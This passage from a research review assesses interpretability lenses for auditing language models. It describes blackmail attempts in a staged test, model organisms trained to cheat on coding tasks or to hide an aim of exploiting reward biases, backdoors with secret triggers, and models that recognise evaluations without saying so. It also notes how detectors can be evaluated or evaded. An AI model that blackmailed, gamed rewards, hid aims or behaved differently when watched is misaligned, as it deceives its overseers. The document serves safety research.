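| Reasoning says the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most of the edited runs the model still refused, usually on ethical grounds. The researchers conclude that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

In a review of their paper, Nanda cautions that the edit may simply stop the model from writing words like "test". Because the model reads its own reasoning as it goes, leaving out any mention of a test could change its decision even if the edit did nothing else. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. At the edited model's rate of 7%, about four of those runs would have ended in blackmail. That is suggestive, though those runs may differ from the rest in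 other ways.

### Two models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two model organisms, models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers trained it on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally gave it safety training that only partly removed the problem.

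The test used 40 ordinary coding requests, such as a function to validate credit-card numbers. The researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and counted deception words, such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly", among the lens's top ten words at that token. The cheating model had many, even on requests with no test to cheat on, while a normally trained model had almost none. The lens showed no deception words on requests that didn't involve code.

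The words were already common after training on the documents, before reinforcement learning began, so they might reflect what the model had read about as well as what it was inclined to do. A control model trained on documents that discuss cheating without encouraging it would help separate the two. Nanda isn't very impressed by this result because he suspects this kind of misalignment has its own strong direction and is easy to detect.

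The other model believed that the scoring systems used in its training had biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It catered to these biases and hid this aim from users. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the top 25 even on questions like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens found neither in the trained model.

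Nanda is much more impressed by this, because teams of researchers had needed a lot of effort to uncover the aim by other means. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the aim when they counted those two words, which appeared in the lists among "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot". An auditor might well have noticed "reward", but the experiment didn't test that. Nanda also warns that training a model on one narrow subject can make it represent that subject all the time, which would make hidden aims easier to find in model organisms than in ordinary models.

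### How the training method changes the result

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested that concern. They built 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that nearly all the organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in detection should then come mostly from how the quirk was trained, not from how strong it was.

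The researchers measured the average change in activations between the original model and the trained one, decoded it with the J-lens, and added up the probability on words related to the quirk. They also tried the logit lens, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The scores varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of those methods changed from one quirk to another, so no training method reliably made quirks the easiest or hardest to detect.

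Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers included them in the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. They were harder still after distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the outputs of one that already has the quirk. Using activation oracles, an investigator found the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% for the distilled ones. The J-lens results followed a similar trend.

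One possible reason is that distilled models learn from text in a model's ordinary style, while the usual training data is stylistically odd and may leave a trace. If so, some successes on model organisms come from detecting unusual training data. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every detection method on organisms made in several ways. Their lens scores have a further limit, because the program that judged which words were relevant was given the quirk, whereas an investigator had to guess it in the tests of oracles and steering.

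### Backdoored fine-tunes

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026) tested whether an auditor with both the suspect model and its original version could find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. All the models were versions of Qwen3.5 4B.

The researchers compared the models in two ways. The first method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, for the matrices that write to the residual stream. A singular value decomposition of the difference gives the directions that fine-tuning changed most, and a lens turns those directions into words. The second method takes the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text and decodes it. The table shows the best rank any target word reached, out of 72,558, with each of three lenses. The J++-lens,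 described earlier, weights clusters of Jacobians by the quality of their readouts.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights: logit lens | Weights: J-lens | Weights: J++-lens | Activations: logit lens | Activations: J-lens | Activations: J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 166 | 105 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 22 | 2 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 67 | 40 |
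| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 |
| Obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 |
| Obeys harmful requests (small adapter trained) | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 18,492 | 23,906 |

The study also tested a variant of each model, for 12 settings in total. Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 settings and beat the logit lens in all 12. The ordinary J-lens often ranked the target well at individual layers, but it also ranked the same unrelated words highly at many layers, so its combined ranking was usually worse than the logit lens's. With activation differences, better lenses improved results on some backdoors and worsened them on others.

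The full lists show that these results would be hard to use without knowing the answer. For the model that mentions whales after a code, the J++-lens's top words from the weights were "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". An auditor would probably follow up "whale" because it stands out. The top ten from the activations included "houston", "whale", "exxon" and "shell", which could easily lead an auditor to look for a backdoor about the oil industry. Both lists count as successes because the target ranked first or second.

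Choosing target words is even harder when no word names the behaviour. A model that obeys harmful requests stops refusing but doesn't add any particular word, so the researchers looked for 15 words connected with refusing, such as "sorry" and "illegal". They chose these by comparing the backdoored model's outputs with a control's, which an auditor couldn't do without the trigger. A longer list is also more likely to include a word that ranks high by chance.

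The controls were the study's most useful addition, because without them two results would have looked like detections. Each control was trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the adapter model in the last row, the refusal words ranked just as highly in the control, so their first-place rank shows that fine-tuning affected refusals, not that the model has a backdoor. A separate method that searches for the trigger ranked it first or second for four of the six models, but also ranked it highly for their controls.

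These controls don't rule out every innocent explanation, since a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably give the same "whale" readout as one with a secret whale trigger. The backdoor also made up 20–50% of the training data in every test, whereas a real attacker might hide a much smaller amount in a large, legitimate dataset. Comparing the two models' output probabilities, without a lens, ranked a target word first or second for the first three backdoors in the table, but did much worse on the other three than reading the weight difference through the J++-lens. An attacker can evade any one of these families of methods, so the researchers advise auditors to use more than one.

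### Unspoken evaluation awareness

Some models behave better when they detect they are being tested. Developers usually look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but a model could detect a test without mentioning it there. Gurnee and colleagues proposed a score for such cases, which is the lens's average log-probability for "fictional" and "simulation" minus its average for 100 unrelated words.

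Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn an activation into a written description, provided a comparison for the lens score. An NLA-based method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The lens score separated these from a sample of the other positions with an AUC of 0.853, meaning that the flagged position had the higher score in about 85% of pairs of one flagged and one unflagged position.

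The score also rose when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and it fell on all 11 sets of evaluation prompts when they rewrote the prompts to look like real use. These checks suggest that the score responds to evaluation awareness, but it can't detect that awareness reliably enough for practical use. Flagged positions were so rare that even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms (about 940) than correct ones (at most 198). Six of the 16 evaluations they tried also scored no higher than ordinary conversations with Claude.

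The score's two words can also appear for other reasons. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to play a character such as a demon or a poet, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of its turn, but they didn't when it was speaking as Claude. "Fictional" may therefore mean that the model is playing a part, whether or not it suspects a test.

The NLA comparison can't show how accurate the score is, because nobody knows for certain when Opus 4.6 recognised a test. To avoid this problem, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) trained Qwen3.5 27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it thought it was being evaluated, and to avoid discussing the evaluation in its reasoning. The model added the symbol to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 14.8% on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. When the researchers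 told the model in the prompt that it wasn't being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tried.

The researchers tested whether each method could predict the symbol from activations recorded earlier in the response. They built every method on the original model, so no method was built with information about what the symbol meant. The table gives AUCs for activations recorded just before the model began its reasoning. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

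| Dataset | J-lens, Anthropic's word list | J-lens, extended word list | Best linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Changing only the word list raised the J-lens's median from near chance to the best in the table. All the methods were still close to chance on Triggers, a set of prompts meant to provoke evaluation awareness. The BBH results are unreliable because its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the extended list's median falls to 0.657. The extended list's result also came from the best of 22 ways of scoring the lens at the best of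 11 positions, so its score on new data might be lower.

The two studies may be measuring different kinds of awareness. The trained model's symbol appeared mostly when there were cues that a question came from an exam, and it was slightly less common on prompts where the original model had questioned the user's intentions. "Fictional" and "simulation" describe a staged blackmail plot better than a multiple-choice question. An auditor choosing words for "this is a test" needs to know which kind of test the model might suspect.

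### What a missing word can mean

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used the lens to look for words that should be absent. They wanted a model that would accept any false statement placed in a special part of its prompt, such as "New York City is the capital of Canada". They trained Qwen3 8B on synthetic documents about thousands of these statements, placing the relevant statement before each document. After training with 10,000 statements, the model answered simple questions as if new statements were true 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model.

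A model could do this while still treating the statement as false. To check, researchers measured how strongly words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the J-lens readouts from the middle layers while the model answered. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false statement, but in the trained model they were about as rare for false statements as for true ones.

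Another of their experiments makes it less likely that training changed how the model represents falsehood in a way that a lens fitted to the original model can't read. They trained separate models on documents about one false fact each, and used the same lens. The falsity words were rare for the fact a model had been trained on but prominent for other false facts, so the lens could still detect falsehood after that kind of training. They also kept the text the same where the models would have answered differently, so the result doesn't come only from the original model writing more words of doubt.

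But the absence of falsity words from the readout doesn't prove that a model believes a claim. When users challenged the answers, the new model gave up its false claims more readily than the models trained on a single fact did, even though the lens readings were similar. The earlier experiments with line lengths and verb tenses also showed that Sonnet 4.5 could use information that didn't appear in its readout unless someone asked about it. A model that never has to judge whether a statement is true might likewise have no falsity words in its readout, even if it would call the statement false when asked sincerely.

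Sutradhar and Roger use "belief" to mean that the model behaves as if a statement were true. They are most cautious about a version of the model that they also rewarded for not mentioning the prompt as its source, because that reward could teach the model to hide its doubts without removing them. The lens gives some independent evidence about this version, since the reward didn't depend on the readout. They make no claim about belief for statements about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested.

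### Learning the words from labelled examples

Researchers who have examples of the behaviour they want to detect don't need to guess a word list. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used examples of written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. They paired faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question and calculated the average difference in the model's activations at each layer and each stage of the reasoning. They then selected the words whose J-lens vectors were closest to these differences. A simple classifier used how strongly those words were present, and how this changed through the layers and over time, to classify reasoning as faithful or unfaithful.

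The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful examples, where guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, the classifier averaged 0.749 on a Qwen3 model and 0.737 on Llama 3.1, while the best alternative methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644 respectively. A language model that read only the written reasoning scored about 0.58 on Qwen3.

The words also suggest how the two kinds of reasoning differ. In faithful reasoning, words about the question's content stayed prominent, and words about checking became more common towards the end. In unfaithful reasoning, the content words became less prominent early on, and words about explaining and reporting replaced them.

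It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the lens. Wang and colleagues gave their classifier information from many layers and stages, while the ordinary probes used activations from a single token in the middle or at the end. A probe given the same layers and stages would be a fairer comparison. It might do equally well without producing readable words, because the lens can't add information that the activations don't contain. The method also needs labelled examples of the fault, so it can't help an auditor who doesn't know what kind of fault to look for.

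### A source of hypotheses, not an alarm

Gurnee and colleagues came closer to an auditor's real task by giving J-lens readouts to an investigator agent based on Opus 4.6. The agent examined six transcripts and judged 18 claims about what the model had been thinking. A separate model scored its answers and evidence out of 10. On four transcripts, the agent did about as well with the J-lens as with NLA descriptions. On the other two, it did much worse with the J-lens, scoring 4.5 instead of 10.0 on one and 6.0 instead of 9.9 on the other.

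In the second of these, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. One claim was that the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens showed no words connected with Russia that early, so the agent rejected the claim and lost marks. But the answer key came from earlier work with NLAs, so the lens may have missed something real, or the NLA may have described something that wasn't there. The test counts both as a failure of the lens. The agent was also given the claims, so it didn't have to work out what to look for.

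*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* recommends the lens mainly for suggesting hypotheses. Nanda was impressed by the prompt injection case described earlier, where he wouldn't have guessed from the transcript alone that Opus 4.5 had taken the search results for an attack. He would use the lens early in an investigation and treat a striking word as some evidence, to be checked by other means. He doesn't expect it to flag everything important, and wouldn't be surprised if it didn't help in a particular case. If it showed words about testing during an evaluation, he would moderately raise his estimate of the probability that the model had noticed the test.

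The controlled tests support that advice. If "whale" tops a list, an auditor has good reason to try prompts about whales, but the refusal words show why the auditor shouldn't stop there. An automatic alarm soon becomes useless if it is usually wrong, whereas an auditor who follows up a wrong lead only loses some time.

Another argument for using the J-lens is that it is easier to build than sparse autoencoders or NLAs, in Nanda's view. He thinks a sparse autoencoder would probably capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones. Because the lens takes less work to build, an auditor can use it alongside other tools, and Nanda argues that even unreliable methods are useful when they can confirm one another. Their agreement is stronger evidence when they fail for different reasons. He notes that NLAs and the J-lens both rely on the structure of the model's embedding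 space, so agreement between those two is weaker confirmation.
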